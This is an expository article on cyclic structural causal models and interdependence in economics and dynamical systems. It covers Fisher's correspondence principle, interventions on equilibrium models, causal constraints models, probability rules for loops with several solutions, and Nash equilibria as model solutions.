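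In *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, Strotz (1960) points out that an economist who approximates slightly delayed effects as immediate has misspecified the model, and examines how this affects the estimates. Strotz assumed that economists observe variables at separate moments. Fisher prefers a view that Ragnar Bentzel and Bent Hansen put forward in 1954–55, in which the data are totals or averages over a period much longer than people take to react.

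In *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models*, Fisher (1967) works out when such averages satisfy simultaneous equations. Divide a year into n short rounds, in which every variable responds to the values in the previous round:

yₖ = Ayₖ₋₁ + b

Here y is the list of endogenous variables, A contains their coefficients, and b contains the effects of outside variables and shocks, which Fisher assumes are constant during the year. Averaging over the n rounds gives

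ȳ = Aȳ + b + A(y₀ − yₙ)/n.

Without the last term, this is the simultaneous model. The term vanishes for all starting values as the rounds become shorter and more numerous only if every eigenvalue of A has an absolute value of at most 1 and none equals 1.

Only one of the two market models passes. Suppose the price starts at 31, one unit too high, and the quantity at 40. If buyers set the price, the price is 0.5 too low after two rounds and 0.25 too high after four. The eigenvalues have an absolute value of about 0.71, so the model passes. If sellers set the price, the price is 2 too low after two rounds and 4 too high after four. The eigenvalues have an absolute value of about 1.41, so the model fails, and the yearly averages do not approach a price of 30 and a quantity of 40.

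This does not prove that sellers cannot set the price in such a market. If buyers and sellers move only halfway towards their new quantity and price in each round, the second process settles down too. Fisher acknowledges that some pattern of delays can generally be found for a model that fails, but argues that economists who ignore short delays want to be able to do so whatever their pattern. That is a reasonable standard for an approximation, but failing it is only a reason to re-examine the equations.

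Fisher applies the same test to every submodel, because a government might control some variables and let the rest adjust. The test rules out 1 as an eigenvalue of any submodel's matrix, so every linear model that passes is simple. The test also limits how strongly feedback can amplify a disturbance.

Fisher tested a version of the Klein–Goldberger model of the US economy that had 23 equations, not counting identities. Testing the full model and about 140 submodels took less than nine minutes of computer time. The repeated calculation converged for the full model and for all but 34 of the submodels. All 34 contained the equations for hours worked and for the number of wage and salary workers, which suggested a possible problem with that pair. But about 50 other submodels containing both equations converged, so Fisher drew only a tentative conclusion.

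Fisher's account of interdependence is convincing for ordinary markets because buyers cannot respond to a price before they learn it. It also gives the yearly equations a causal meaning. If the government holds the price at 20 in every round, not just one, average demand for the year approaches 60.

Some interdependence remains no matter how short we make the time periods. Accounting identities hold at every moment, so Fisher substitutes them out before applying the test. Fisher also makes an exception for markets with a few large rivals, where each firm's decision depends on what it thinks the others will do. Shorter time periods do not remove this mutual dependence, which is a subject for game theory.

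### Is it legitimate to delete an equation?

Heckman and Pinto (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, agree with Haavelmo that simultaneous equations describe causal effects, but object to Pearl's way of calculating them. They find it implausible in many economic settings to assume that one equation can be shut down without changing the others. If the supply equation stopped operating, for example, buyers might fear shortages and want 15 more units at every price, which would raise demand at a price of 20 from 60 to 75.

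Their alternative keeps every equation in place. It requires an outside variable that affects only one equation, and price and quantity must be solvable, at least locally, in terms of the outside variables. If an extra unit of rainfall raises supply by one at every price, the price falls by 1/3 and the quantity rises by 2/3. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −2, the slope of demand. If an extra unit of income raises demand by one at every price, price and quantity both rise by 1/3, and the ratio is 1, the slope of supply.

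These calculations recover both slopes without intervening in the market. But the slope of demand predicts the effect of a price ceiling only if buyers follow the same demand curve under the ceiling, so we must still assume that the demand equation is stable. Heckman and Pinto also define the effect of fixing one variable as the value that the other variable's equation then gives. Fixing the price at 20 gives a demand of 60, the same as under do(P = 20).

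Pearl made a similar point about an earlier version of their argument, *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* (2013), which used an operator called "fix". He argues in *Reflections on Heckman and Pinto's "Causal Analysis After Haavelmo"* (2013) that "fix" and "do" are logically equivalent. His example is a manufacturer whose price has tracked its costs for years and who now considers doubling the price. Deleting the old pricing equation represents this decision accurately, because the manufacturer would stop following that equation.

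Pearl's 2014 paper treats side effects as part of the intervention. If a price ceiling causes hoarding, the modeller should replace the price equation and also add 15 to the demand equation, which makes the shortage 45. The modeller still needs knowledge of the market to tell whether buyers would hoard, because this can't be derived from either notation.

The remaining disagreement is about how to identify effects. Heckman and Pinto (2013) state that directed acyclic graphs cannot in general represent simultaneous causality. They are right about these graphs, but Forré and Mooij's version of the do-calculus covers SCMs with loops.

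Heckman and Pinto's stronger objection to the do-calculus is that it ignores assumptions about the form of the equations. The rainfall calculation depends on such an assumption, that the slope of demand is the same every year. If the slope varied with u, the ratio would not in general equal the average slope. Pearl accepts that a graph alone usually does not identify the average effect in models of this kind, and regards the do-calculus as a way to find out when further assumptions are necessary. An economist studying this market would still need to justify an assumption such as a constant slope before using rainfall to predict the effect of a price ceiling.

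## Do cyclic equations describe processes that settle down over time?

On the most common interpretation, the solution of a cyclic model is the state in which a process comes to rest. The process runs forward in time, so nothing in it causes its own past. The main alternative is Fisher's interpretation, in which the equations describe averages over many short rounds. The resting-state interpretation gives many loops a clear meaning, but even when a model has exactly one solution, the underlying process may almost never reach it.

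### From a process to structural equations

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start from differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change. For the loop x = 0.5y + e, y = 0.5x + u, a suitable process is

dx/dt = 0.5y + e − x

dy/dt = 0.5x + u − y

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and e and u are constants. Each variable moves towards the value its structural equation gives, and slows down as it gets closer.

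At rest both rates are zero, so 0 = 0.5y + e − x and 0 = 0.5x + u − y. Mooij and colleagues label each equation with the variable whose rate it came from. Without the labels, we couldn't tell which equation to replace when someone intervenes on x. Solving each equation for the variable in its label gives back x = 0.5y + e and y = 0.5x + u. This step requires each variable to settle at a single value, from any starting point, when we hold the others fixed.

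An intervention on the process holds a variable x at a constant value c at all times. Mooij and colleagues model this as a controller that adds κ(c − x) to the rate of change of x, which pushes x back toward c. As κ grows without limit, the controller overrides everything else that affects x.

We can intervene on the process and then derive the SCM, or derive the SCM first and then intervene on it. Mooij and colleagues prove that both orders give the same SCM, provided the settling requirement holds before and after the intervention. If the intervened process also ends in the same state from every starting point, that state is the only solution of the intervened SCM.

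In *From Random Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, Bongers and Mooij (2018) allow the starting values, coefficients and outside disturbances to be random, as long as the disturbances eventually level off. In their version, each structural equation sets a variable equal to itself plus its rate of change. For example, the market equation P = P + (D − S) describes a price that rises at the rate D − S.

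Their version also allows several resting states. Any state in which the process settles is a solution of the SCM. Conversely, for every solution, some path of the process settles there, but that path may have started there.

### A solution that the process moves away from

The equations x = 2y + e and y = x + u have the single solution x = −(e + 2u), y = −(e + u). Since 1 − ab = −1, the model is simple. The corresponding process is

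dx/dt = 2y + e − x

dy/dt = x + u − y

If e = 1 and u = 0, the solution is x = y = −1. If both variables start at zero, x first rises because of e, then y rises because of x, and this raises x further. After ten units of time, x is about 75 and y about 53, and both are still growing. The SCM implies that raising e lowers x, but in the process, raising e increases x. Adding up the effect of e on x over successive rounds of the cycle gives 1 + 2 + 4 + …, which has no finite sum, even though the formula 1/(1 − ab) still gives −1.

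The process reaches the solution, its resting state, only from starting points on one line. On that line, x and y are on opposite sides of their resting values, and x is √2 times as far from its resting value as y is from its own. From all other starting points, which are almost all of them, the distance from the solution eventually grows by about half in each unit of time.

If we now hold y at 1, the first equation becomes dx/dt = 2 + e − x, and x settles at 2 + e from any starting point. This is also the solution of the SCM after do(y = 1). Holding x at 1 makes y settle at 1 + u in the same way. Mooij and colleagues' construction applies to this process because each variable settles when we hold the other fixed. But their guarantee that the process settles at the solution does not cover the system without interventions.

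A real controller has a finite strength κ. When e = u = 0 and the controller steers y towards 1, the process settles only if κ > 1, and y comes to rest at κ/(κ − 1). With κ = 11, this is 1.1, and a unit rise in e still raises y by 0.1. A thermostat is therefore a poor model of do(temperature = 20), which would hold the temperature at exactly 20. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that feedback controls and organisms' self-regulating mechanisms do not keep variables constant, although scientists often describe them that way.

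If each variable in the pair x = ay + e, y = bx + u moves continuously towards the value its equation gives, the process settles exactly when ab is below 1, however fast each variable moves. The pair x = 2y + e, y = −3x + u has ab = −6, so the process spirals in towards the solution. If we instead used the same two equations to compute each round from the last, deviations from the solution would grow sixfold every two rounds.

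With three variables, whether the process settles can depend on how fast each variable adjusts. One example is a ring in which each variable equals −2.1 times the previous one plus noise. The model is simple, but if all three variables adjust equally fast, the process swings ever more widely around the solution. If one of them adjusts ten times as fast as the others, the process settles. The structural equations are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether anyone will observe the solution.

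### Holding a variable and pushing it

In the stable loop with coefficients of 0.5 and e = u = 0, holding x at 1 eventually brings y to 0.5. If someone only shocks x, moving it to 1 and letting go, y rises to about 0.19 and then both variables return to zero. The do-operator describes the first action, which philosophers call a *clamp*.

Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* that medical trials can confuse the two kinds of effect. In their simplest example, a treatment removes about 60% of a tumour's cells on day 10. The tumour then follows the untreated growth curve ten days late and approaches the same final size. A trial will find a large effect if it measures the tumour soon after treatment, but almost none if it measures much later.

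Steele and colleagues say that an intervention has no effect on the *dynamics* if the system then follows a path it could have followed without the intervention, from another starting state or time. Changing the dynamics requires changing a parameter. In one of their models, milder cells hold back aggressive ones. Cutting the capacity for milder cells from 0.8 to 0.2 changes where the system comes to rest. With the parameters of their first simulation, the volume of aggressive cells at rest rises from about 0.55 to 0.71. In an SCM, this change in capacity would be a functional intervention.

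A shock can still have a lasting effect if the system has more than one resting state, because it can move the system from one to another.

### Does the order of intervening and settling matter?

Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion from Mooij and colleagues. Dash finds that, for some systems, intervening on a process and then letting it settle gives a different result from letting it settle first and then intervening on the resulting equilibrium model.

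The main example is a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston, in a heat bath that fixes the temperature. In the units used here, pressure times volume is 6. The weight on the piston balances a pressure of 2, so the gas comes to rest at a volume of 3. If someone pins the piston at a volume of 2, the pressure rises to 3.

Dash derives the equilibrium model with a version of Simon's causal ordering. The weight determines the pressure, which together with the temperature determines the volume, so the equations are P = 2 and V = 6/P. In this model, do(V = 2) replaces only the equation for V, so the pressure wrongly stays at 2. Data from the free piston would suggest the same model, because pressure varies only with the weight, while volume varies with both weight and temperature. Dash showed in simulations that models learned from equilibrium data can give wrong results for interventions in this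 way.

In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger replies that we should not expect the two orders to agree. Pinning the piston breaks the feedback that would have brought the gas to equilibrium, and the gas reaches a different equilibrium instead. The equilibrium model of the free piston fails to predict the effect of inserting the pin, just as the model of the pinned piston fails to predict the effect of removing it. Weinberger concludes that an adequate causal model need not predict the effects of interventions on every variable it contains.

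That is a fair defence of the two separate models, but the labels that Mooij and colleagues put on equations allow a single model to cover both cases. Suppose the piston moves outward at a speed equal to the pressure minus 2. The condition P = 2 then comes from the rate of change of the volume, so its label is V, even though it mentions only P. In the form that Bongers and Mooij use, the model is

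P = 6/V

V = V + (P − 2)

Its solution is P = 2, V = 3. The intervention do(V = 2) removes the second equation, and the first gives P = 3, as it should. After do(P = 3), the second equation becomes V = V + 1, which has no solution. This also fits the physics, because if someone could hold the pressure at 3 while the gas expanded, the piston would never stop. Dash describes a similar case in which fixing the force on the underside of the piston leaves the system with no equilibrium.

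Dash's model goes wrong where the ordering reassigns the condition P = 2 from volume to pressure. We get the same result whether we intervene before or after the system settles, as long as we keep track of which variable's motion each equation describes. Equilibrium data alone do not contain this information.

### Resting states that depend on the starting point

Labels are not enough when a system's starting values determine where it comes to rest. In a common type of chemical reaction, a substrate flows into a vessel and binds to an enzyme, forming a complex. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product and the free enzyme, and the product drains away. Write S, E, C and P for the concentrations of substrate, free enzyme, complex and product. With every rate constant set to 1, the equations are

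dS/dt = 1 − SE + C

dE/dt = −SE + 2C

dC/dt = SE − 2C

dP/dt = C − P

At rest, C = 1, P = 1, and S and E can be any positive numbers whose product is 2. But each enzyme molecule is either free or bound, so E + C keeps its starting value. If that total is 2, the reaction settles at E = 1 and S = 2. If it is 3, the reaction settles at E = 2 and S = 1. A single addition of one unit of enzyme therefore moves the reaction permanently from the first resting state to the second.

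*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) proves that no SCM with these four variables can represent all of this. When we hold any three fixed, the fourth settles at a value that does not depend on its starting point, and an SCM has to reproduce that value. This determines all four structural equations. But without an intervention, those equations have many solutions, and they contain no information about the starting values that could select one.

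Blom and colleagues propose *causal constraints models* instead. In an SCM, an equation stops applying exactly when someone intervenes on its own variable. In a causal constraints model, each equation comes with an explicit list of the interventions under which it applies. The four resting conditions follow the usual rule, and Blom and colleagues add two more constraints:

- E + C equals its starting value, unless someone intervenes on E or C.
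- S − E equals its starting value if someone holds C fixed and intervenes on neither S nor E.

The second constraint matters only for do(C = 1). If someone holds C at any other value, S − E changes at a constant rate and the reaction never settles. With both constraints, the model has one solution for every intervention after which the reaction settles, and no solution for the others. It correctly implies, for example, that holding S fixed makes C depend on the starting values, and that holding E fixed makes S independent of them.

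Every system of differential equations whose path is determined by its starting values has a causal constraints model, but the model constructed in the general proof just lists a separate constraint for each set of variables that someone might fix. A compact model like the one for the enzyme reaction requires finding the quantities that the process conserves. Causal constraints models also lacked a graph when Blom and colleagues introduced them, so researchers could not read independencies from them as they can with SCMs. If nobody will intervene on the complex, an ordinary SCM for the other three concentrations is enough, with the total amount of enzyme as an exogenous variable.

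The framework also covers processes that never settle. In the standard Lotka–Volterra model, the rabbit and wolf populations have a resting state at which both survive, but they rise and fall around it forever unless they start there. An SCM built from the resting conditions still has that state as a solution, whereas the causal constraints model has no solution unless the populations start at rest.

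If a park authority holds the number of wolves fixed, the rabbits die out when that number is above a certain threshold and multiply without limit when it is below. Mooij and colleagues overlooked the second case when they described extinction as the outcome for every number of wolves except the threshold. Fisher's reading works better for the undisturbed populations, because their averages over a full cycle equal the resting values. This is because each population ends the cycle where it began, so its average growth rate is zero.

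### Modelling the process directly

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by including time in the model. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) replaces resting values with long-run motions, so a variable's "value" can be an endless oscillation. For example, in a row of masses connected by springs, if someone moves one mass back and forth in a regular rhythm, friction eventually brings the others into the same rhythm.

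If random disturbances never stop, a system may settle into a stable probability distribution instead of a fixed state. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (2026) studies processes that repeatedly redraw one variable at a time given the current values of the others. The paper notes that without this assumption about the process, an intervention may leave no equilibrium distribution. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) studies vector autoregressions, in which each variable is a linear function of earlier values plus new random noise. Beretta derives SCMs for their equilibria under stability assumptions and also uses the full process to forecast how an intervention's effects develop over time.

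Boeken and Mooij use whole histories as variables, and they regard models that leave time unspecified as inherently ambiguous. They can also split each history into intervals, so that a modeller can fix a variable during one interval and leave it free in the next. This represents a temporary intervention, which a single do-operator on an equilibrium model cannot express.

Models that follow a process over time need more information than models of its resting states. Measuring often enough to follow the process can be expensive or impossible, and if some variables are hidden, there may be no differential equation for the rest. An equilibrium SCM, which describes only the resting states, needs only the final distribution of any hidden common causes, and we can often remove variables from it without changing its predictions about the others. Mooij and colleagues recommend an equilibrium SCM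 when a system settles faster than anyone can measure it, or when the data consist of single snapshots. It does not predict how long an effect takes to appear. A modeller also needs some reason to think that the system settles after the intervention in question, such as friction in a row of springs, or repeated experiments that end in the same state from different starting points.

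## What can be said when an intervention leaves no solution or many?

A modeller who knows the process behind a loop can follow it and see where it settles. With only the equations to go on, there may be nothing to choose between several solutions. Take a fair coin U that lands 0 or 1, and three variables with the same two values:

- X = Y
- Y = X if Z = 1 and U = 0, and Y = 0 otherwise
- Z = 0

Z is a switch that is normally off, so X and Y are both 0. The intervention do(Z = 1) turns it on. If U = 1, the equations become X = Y and Y = 0, so X and Y stay at 0. If U = 0, they become X = Y and Y = X, which have two solutions, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The probability that X = 1 after the intervention therefore depends on which solution occurs when U = 0.

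| Response | Probability that U = 0 | Probability that X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give no answer | 1/2 | undefined |
| Report every possibility | 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1/2 |
| Reject solutions that support only themselves | 1/2 | 0 |
| Split the probability evenly for each value of U | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Cut the loop and keep the runs that agree | 2/3 | 1/3 |

### Giving no answer, or ruling the intervention out

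One option is to treat an intervention as undefined unless it leaves exactly one solution. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) describes two people, Anna and Kilian, who hear the doorbell and will each answer the door if the other does not. In an earlier theory by Vennekens and colleagues, causal rules describe a process in time, and this example has no answer because the outcome depends on which rule applies first. But giving no answer loses information, because exactly one person answers the door in both solutions, just as X equals Y in every solution of the coin example.

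A modeller can also exclude in advance interventions that might leave no solution or many. Saha and colleagues do this by limiting how far an intervention may scale up an equation. Allowing only simple SCMs is stricter, since one perfect intervention without a unique solution rules out the whole model. A similar choice arises in control theory. According to *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021), Witsenhausen required a unique solution under every combination of policies, while later authors required one only under the policy of interest. Under the later requirement, we could still use the coin model to predict the effect of do(Y = 1).

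The list of allowed interventions in the models of Halpern and Peters can serve the same purpose, but using it means losing a complete set of axioms. The list also does not distinguish an intervention that nobody could carry out from one whose result the modeller cannot predict. Anyone can turn on a switch, so excluding do(Z = 1) would leave a reasonable question unanswered.

### Reporting every possibility

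In Halpern's logic, we can state separately what holds in every solution and what holds in at least one. When the model includes probabilities, we can instead give the range of probabilities that its solutions allow. The exogenous variables keep their stated distribution in every solution of an SCM, so the coin stays fair. X can be 1 only if U = 0, and in that case any random choice between the two solutions satisfies the equations. The probability that X = 1 can therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. This range requires no further assumptions, but it may be too wide to guide a decision.

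A model that allows several outcomes is not necessarily faulty. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, lets an equation return a set of values. In one example, an untreated patient is certain to die, but a treated patient may live or die. If the patient went untreated and died, it is true both that they might have lived with treatment and that they might still have died. An ordinary SCM would need an exogenous variable that determines whether the treated patient lives. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) argues that even some simple nondeterministic models have no realistic deterministic extension, so adding such a variable is not always a solution.

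These models are acyclic, and every equation returns at least one value, so a solution always exists. But they are closely related to cyclic models. Beckers credits Joris Mooij with observing that an equation that permits several values for Y is equivalent to an ordinary equation with a self-cycle: Y = Y if the value is permitted, and Y = Y + 1 if it is not.

Nondeterminism also complicates counterfactuals. Suppose the patient received treatment and recovered. Would they have recovered if someone had set the treatment to the value it already had? Beckers requires an equation to return its actual value whenever its inputs have their actual values, so the patient would still have recovered. A related theory by Barbero, which also covers loops, preserves only the values of variables that are not downstream of the intervention, so under that theory the patient might have died. Beckers's approach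 is better, because an intervention that changes nothing should not put a known recovery in doubt.

In the probabilistic version of Beckers's theory, the modeller supplies a probability for each value an equation can return. We could similarly assign probabilities to a loop's solutions by running the system many times with the switch on and counting how often each solution occurs. This requires data, because the equations do not contain these frequencies.

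### Selecting one solution

A selection rule gives a reason to prefer some solutions over others. If we know the process behind the equations, we can prefer stable resting states. Rückschloß and Weitkämper instead use a rule from logic programming. Under this rule, every explanation must start outside the loop, and a statement is false unless something supports it. In the solution (1, 1), X and Y are each 1 only because the other is. The rule excludes this solution as circular and leaves (0, 0), so the probability that X = 1 is 0.

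This rule treats 0 and 1 differently. If we recorded the same system with X′ = 1 − X and Y′ = 1 − Y, the loop would become X′ = Y′, Y′ = X′, and the rule would select X′ = Y′ = 0, the solution it rejected before. The rule therefore suits variables with a natural default, such as a door that stays shut unless someone opens it. It also does not always leave a single solution. When Anna and Kilian both hear the bell, either may answer, because staying seated needs no explanation.

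David Deutsch's rule for time travel looks for a probability distribution that the loop maps to itself, rather than a single assignment of values.

### Cutting the loop and keeping the runs that agree

The construction behind p-separation also gives Ferradini and colleagues a rule for assigning probabilities to solutions. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of variables such that deleting every arrow out of them leaves no loop.
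2. Give each chosen variable a stand-in, which is equally likely to take any of the variable's possible values. The stand-in replaces the variable as an input to other equations.
3. Run the resulting acyclic model, in which each chosen variable still gets a value from its own equation.
4. Keep only the runs in which every chosen variable equals its stand-in, and read the probabilities from those runs.

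To apply this to the coin example after do(Z = 1), we can cut the arrow from Y to X. X then copies the stand-in, and there are four equally likely runs:

| U | Stand-in for Y | X | Y | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Two of the three remaining runs have U = 0, and one has X = 1, which gives the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

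Ferradini and colleagues prove that the rule is equivalent to a formula. Let N(u) be the number of solutions when the exogenous variables have the values u, and let N̄ be the average of N(u), weighted by the probability P(u). Then

P(x, u) = P(u)/N̄ if x solves the equations for u, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, N(0) = 2 and N(1) = 1, so N̄ = 1.5. Each of the three solutions has probability (1/2)/1.5 = 1/3, which matches the table.

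The cut does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same whichever variables we cut. The stand-in does not have to be uniform, as long as the selection compensates. If the stand-in is 1 three times as often as 0, we keep only a third of the matching runs in which it is 1. Without this correction, cutting an arrow would distort even a model without loops. For example, if B copies a fair coin A and we cut the arrow between them, A would be 1 in three quarters of the remaining runs.

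In an acyclic model, the probability of an assignment is the product, over all variables, of the probability that the variable's equation returns its assigned value given its inputs. In a cyclic model we can still calculate this product for each assignment, but the products add up to N̄, so they are probabilities only if N̄ = 1. Ferradini and colleagues call this property *average unique solvability*. In the coin example the products add up to 1.5, so we have to divide them by 1.5 to get probabilities.

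Every uniquely solvable model is averagely uniquely solvable, but the converse is false. In the researchers' counterexample, x₁ copies x₂, while x₂ copies x₁ if a fair coin lands 0 and takes the opposite value if it lands 1. The model has two solutions in the first case and none in the second, so the average number of solutions is 1. The usual product gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 1/2 each, as the rule does. But the coin lands 0 in every run we keep, even though its factor in the product is still 1/2. The factorisation can therefore hold even when its factors are not the observed probabilities.

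### Should a loop change the odds of an earlier coin?

Ferradini and colleagues leave interventions to future work. If we apply their rule to the equations that remain after an intervention, turning on the switch raises the probability that U = 0 from 1/2 to 2/3, although no path leads from the switch to the coin. The size of the change depends on how finely we measure X and Y. If X and Y each had ten possible values instead of two, the loop would have ten solutions when U = 0, and the probability that U = 0 would be 10/11.

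Rückschloß and Weitkämper rule out such effects with two principles. *Causal irrelevance*, which they take from Williamson, requires that adding unobserved effects to a model not change the probabilities of anything else. *Non-interference*, which follows from causal irrelevance, requires that an intervention affect only what is downstream of it.

An even split for each value of the coin keeps the coin fair but can violate both principles. Suppose Anna hears the doorbell with probability 2/3 and Kilian, independently, with probability 3/4. Only Anna hears it with probability 1/6, and both hear it with probability 1/2. If each of them answers half the time when both hear it, Anna answers with probability 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12.

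Now suppose it is Halloween, and the callers are two children, Lukas and Martina. Anna would give them a bar of chocolate, which each child will eat if the other does not. Kilian would give them nothing. When both adults hear the bell, there are three solutions, and Anna answers in two of them. Splitting the probability evenly among the three solutions raises the probability that Anna answers to 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. If Martina decides not to eat chocolate, that probability falls back to 5/12, so her choice affects who opened the door.

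Rückschloß and Weitkämper avoid this by taking the strongly connected components in causal order and splitting the probability within each one, given the values of the earlier ones. The adults form one component and the children a later one, so the chocolate cannot affect the door. The table compares the probability that Anna answers under the three rules:

| Rule | No chocolate | Chocolate | Martina declines |
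|---|---|---|---|
| Even split for each combination of who hears the bell | 5/12 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Even split within each component in turn | 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Cut the loop and keep the runs that agree | 4/9 | 8/13 | 4/9 |

Solving a model one component at a time works only if each component has a solution whatever values the earlier ones take. Neal's counterexample to d-separation violates this condition. C and D only copy each other, so they can both be 0 or both be 1, but the later pair, F and G, has a solution only if A + B + C is even. If the two solutions for C and D were given equal probability, F and G would have no solution half the time.

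No other rule can satisfy causal irrelevance here and still give the unique solution whenever there is one. If we change the equation for F so that the sum must be odd, the only solution has the opposite value of C. But the equations for C and D are the same in both models, so causal irrelevance requires C to behave the same way in both.

There is still a good reason to leave the coin's odds unchanged, because they are an input to the model, whereas C has no odds until the equations determine it. In Neal's model, the later loop fixes C and leaves the coins A and B fair. A probability of 2/3 for U = 0 would be right if an experimenter guessed Y at random, ran the system and recorded only the correct guesses, since every guess is correct when U = 0 but only half are when U = 1. Someone who flips a coin and then turns on an ordinary switch should expect U = 0 half the time.

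### Does "no solution" mean that an intervention is impossible?

Some interventions are logically impossible. If total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. An ordinary SCM permits this, because the intervention replaces all three equations. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) add a set of permitted combinations of values to the model, and every solution must belong to this set, even after an intervention. The cholesterol intervention then correctly leaves no solution.

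In other cases the intervention is possible but the modeller has described it incompletely. In another of their examples, one variable gives the temperature in Celsius and another gives it in Fahrenheit. An equation sets the Celsius variable to 35, and a constraint ties the two scales together. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 leaves no solution, because 104°F is 40°C and the equation still requires 35°C. Every claim about the result is then vacuously true, including the claim that a patient who suffers heatstroke at 40°C would be fine.

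Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that *disconnects* a variable by deleting its equation without choosing a value for it. If we disconnect the Celsius variable and set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the constraint gives 40°C and the patient suffers heatstroke.

The same operation distinguishes different ways of carrying out an intervention. Suppose a point lies at (3, 4), and we want to change its first coordinate to 6. Sliding the point horizontally puts it at (6, 4), and moving it directly away from the origin puts it at (6, 8). Rotating it around the origin cannot work, because the point would stay at a distance of 5 and its first coordinate could not exceed 5. The modeller specifies the method by choosing which variables to disconnect. Disconnecting too many can leave several solutions. For example, if we set total cholesterol and disconnect every kind of cholesterol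 that contributes to it, any amounts with the right sum are possible.

The case for blaming the model is strongest when someone could actually carry out the intervention. Mooij and colleagues quote Pearl's view that any subset of the structural equations is itself a valid model of reality under some set of interventions. If so, the equations that an intervention leaves in place should not contradict each other. In the household model, multiplying the right-hand side of the income equation by 5 left no solution, but households under such a reform would still have some income. More likely, their consumption would stop rising linearly with income.

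A third possibility is that the equations correctly describe resting states but the system never rests. In an electric buzzer, a current flows when a contact is closed, and the current powers a magnet that pulls the contact open. Let X be 1 if current flows and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the contact is closed and 0 if it is open. The equations are then X = Y and Y = 1 − X, which have no solution. We can still connect the buzzer, and its contact then opens and closes until someone disconnects it. To predict the pitch, we would need a model that includes time.

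Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the buzzer is connected. Under the rule of Ferradini and colleagues, we would discard every run in which it is connected, because those runs have no solution, and conclude that the coin never lands on the side that connects it. Rückschloß and Weitkämper object that this reasons backwards, from a missing effect to the absence of its cause. They consider only models that have at least one solution for every combination of outside events. The buzzer model doesn't meet this condition, and its equations need to change because the coin will still connect the buzzer half the time.

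## Is a Nash equilibrium a solution of a cyclic causal model?

In a game, players' best choices often depend on each other. A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the highest possible payoff, given what the others choose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others'. If each player has exactly one best response to every combination of the others' choices, we can write that player's best response as a structural equation. The solutions of the resulting model are the game's Nash equilibria.

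Some games have no such solution, and others have several. In matching pennies, players A and B each show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ. The best responses are A = B and B = not A. These equations, which also describe the electric buzzer, have no solution, so the game has no equilibrium in which each player simply picks a side. In a coordination game, both players want to make the same choice. For example, a couple may be choosing between boxing and opera, and each would rather go together than apart. The best responses are A = B and B = A, and the equilibria are both going to boxing and both going to the opera.

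### Two competing firms

Fisher traced most economic loops to coarse time periods, but made an exception for markets with a few large rivals. Antoine Augustin Cournot published the standard model of such a market in 1838. Suppose two firms with no costs choose quantities q₁ and q₂, and the price is then 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest where 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0. The same holds for firm 2, so the best responses are

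q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2

q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2

The only solution is q₁ = q₂ = 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16. The model is simple, because 1 − ab = 3/4.

The intervention do(q₁ = 6) deletes the first equation, and the second gives q₂ = 3. The price falls to 3, but firm 1's profit rises to 18. When firm 2 responds according to the second equation, firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which peaks at q₁ = 6. The intervention therefore reproduces the outcome of a different game, in which firm 1 moves first and firm 2 sees firm 1's quantity before choosing its own.

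Firm 1 can gain by leaving the equilibrium only if firm 2 changes its quantity in response. The definition of Nash equilibrium compares firm 1's options with q₂ held at 4, and producing 6 then lowers the price to 2 and firm 1's profit to 12. Firm 2's equation gives its best quantity for each value of q₁, but firm 2 can follow it only if it knows or correctly predicts q₁. If the firms choose at the same time and firm 1 changes its mind at the last minute, q₂ stays at 4. The cyclic model instead gives the effect of a change that firm 2 knows about before it chooses.

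### When a best response is a set

Matching pennies does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B show heads. A should always show heads if b is above 1/2, and always tails if b is below 1/2. If b is 1/2, every value of a does equally well. B's best responses are the reverse, so the only equilibrium is a = b = 1/2.

A structural equation for a must return a single value when b = 1/2. We could write one that returns 1/2, but A's payoffs don't favor that value. If the equation returned 1 instead, the model would have no solution. To represent the game faithfully, we have to replace each function with a relation that lists all the best responses.

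John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players can randomise. His proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set S in Euclidean space. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If a relation assigns each point of S a non-empty convex subset of S, and the relation's graph is closed, then at least one point belongs to its own assigned subset.

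Here S contains every combination of the players' probabilities. The best responses form a convex set because a random mixture of two best responses is also a best response. The graph is closed because expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. Unlike Banach's theorem for contractions, Kakutani's theorem does not imply that the solution is unique.

### Loops among decision rules

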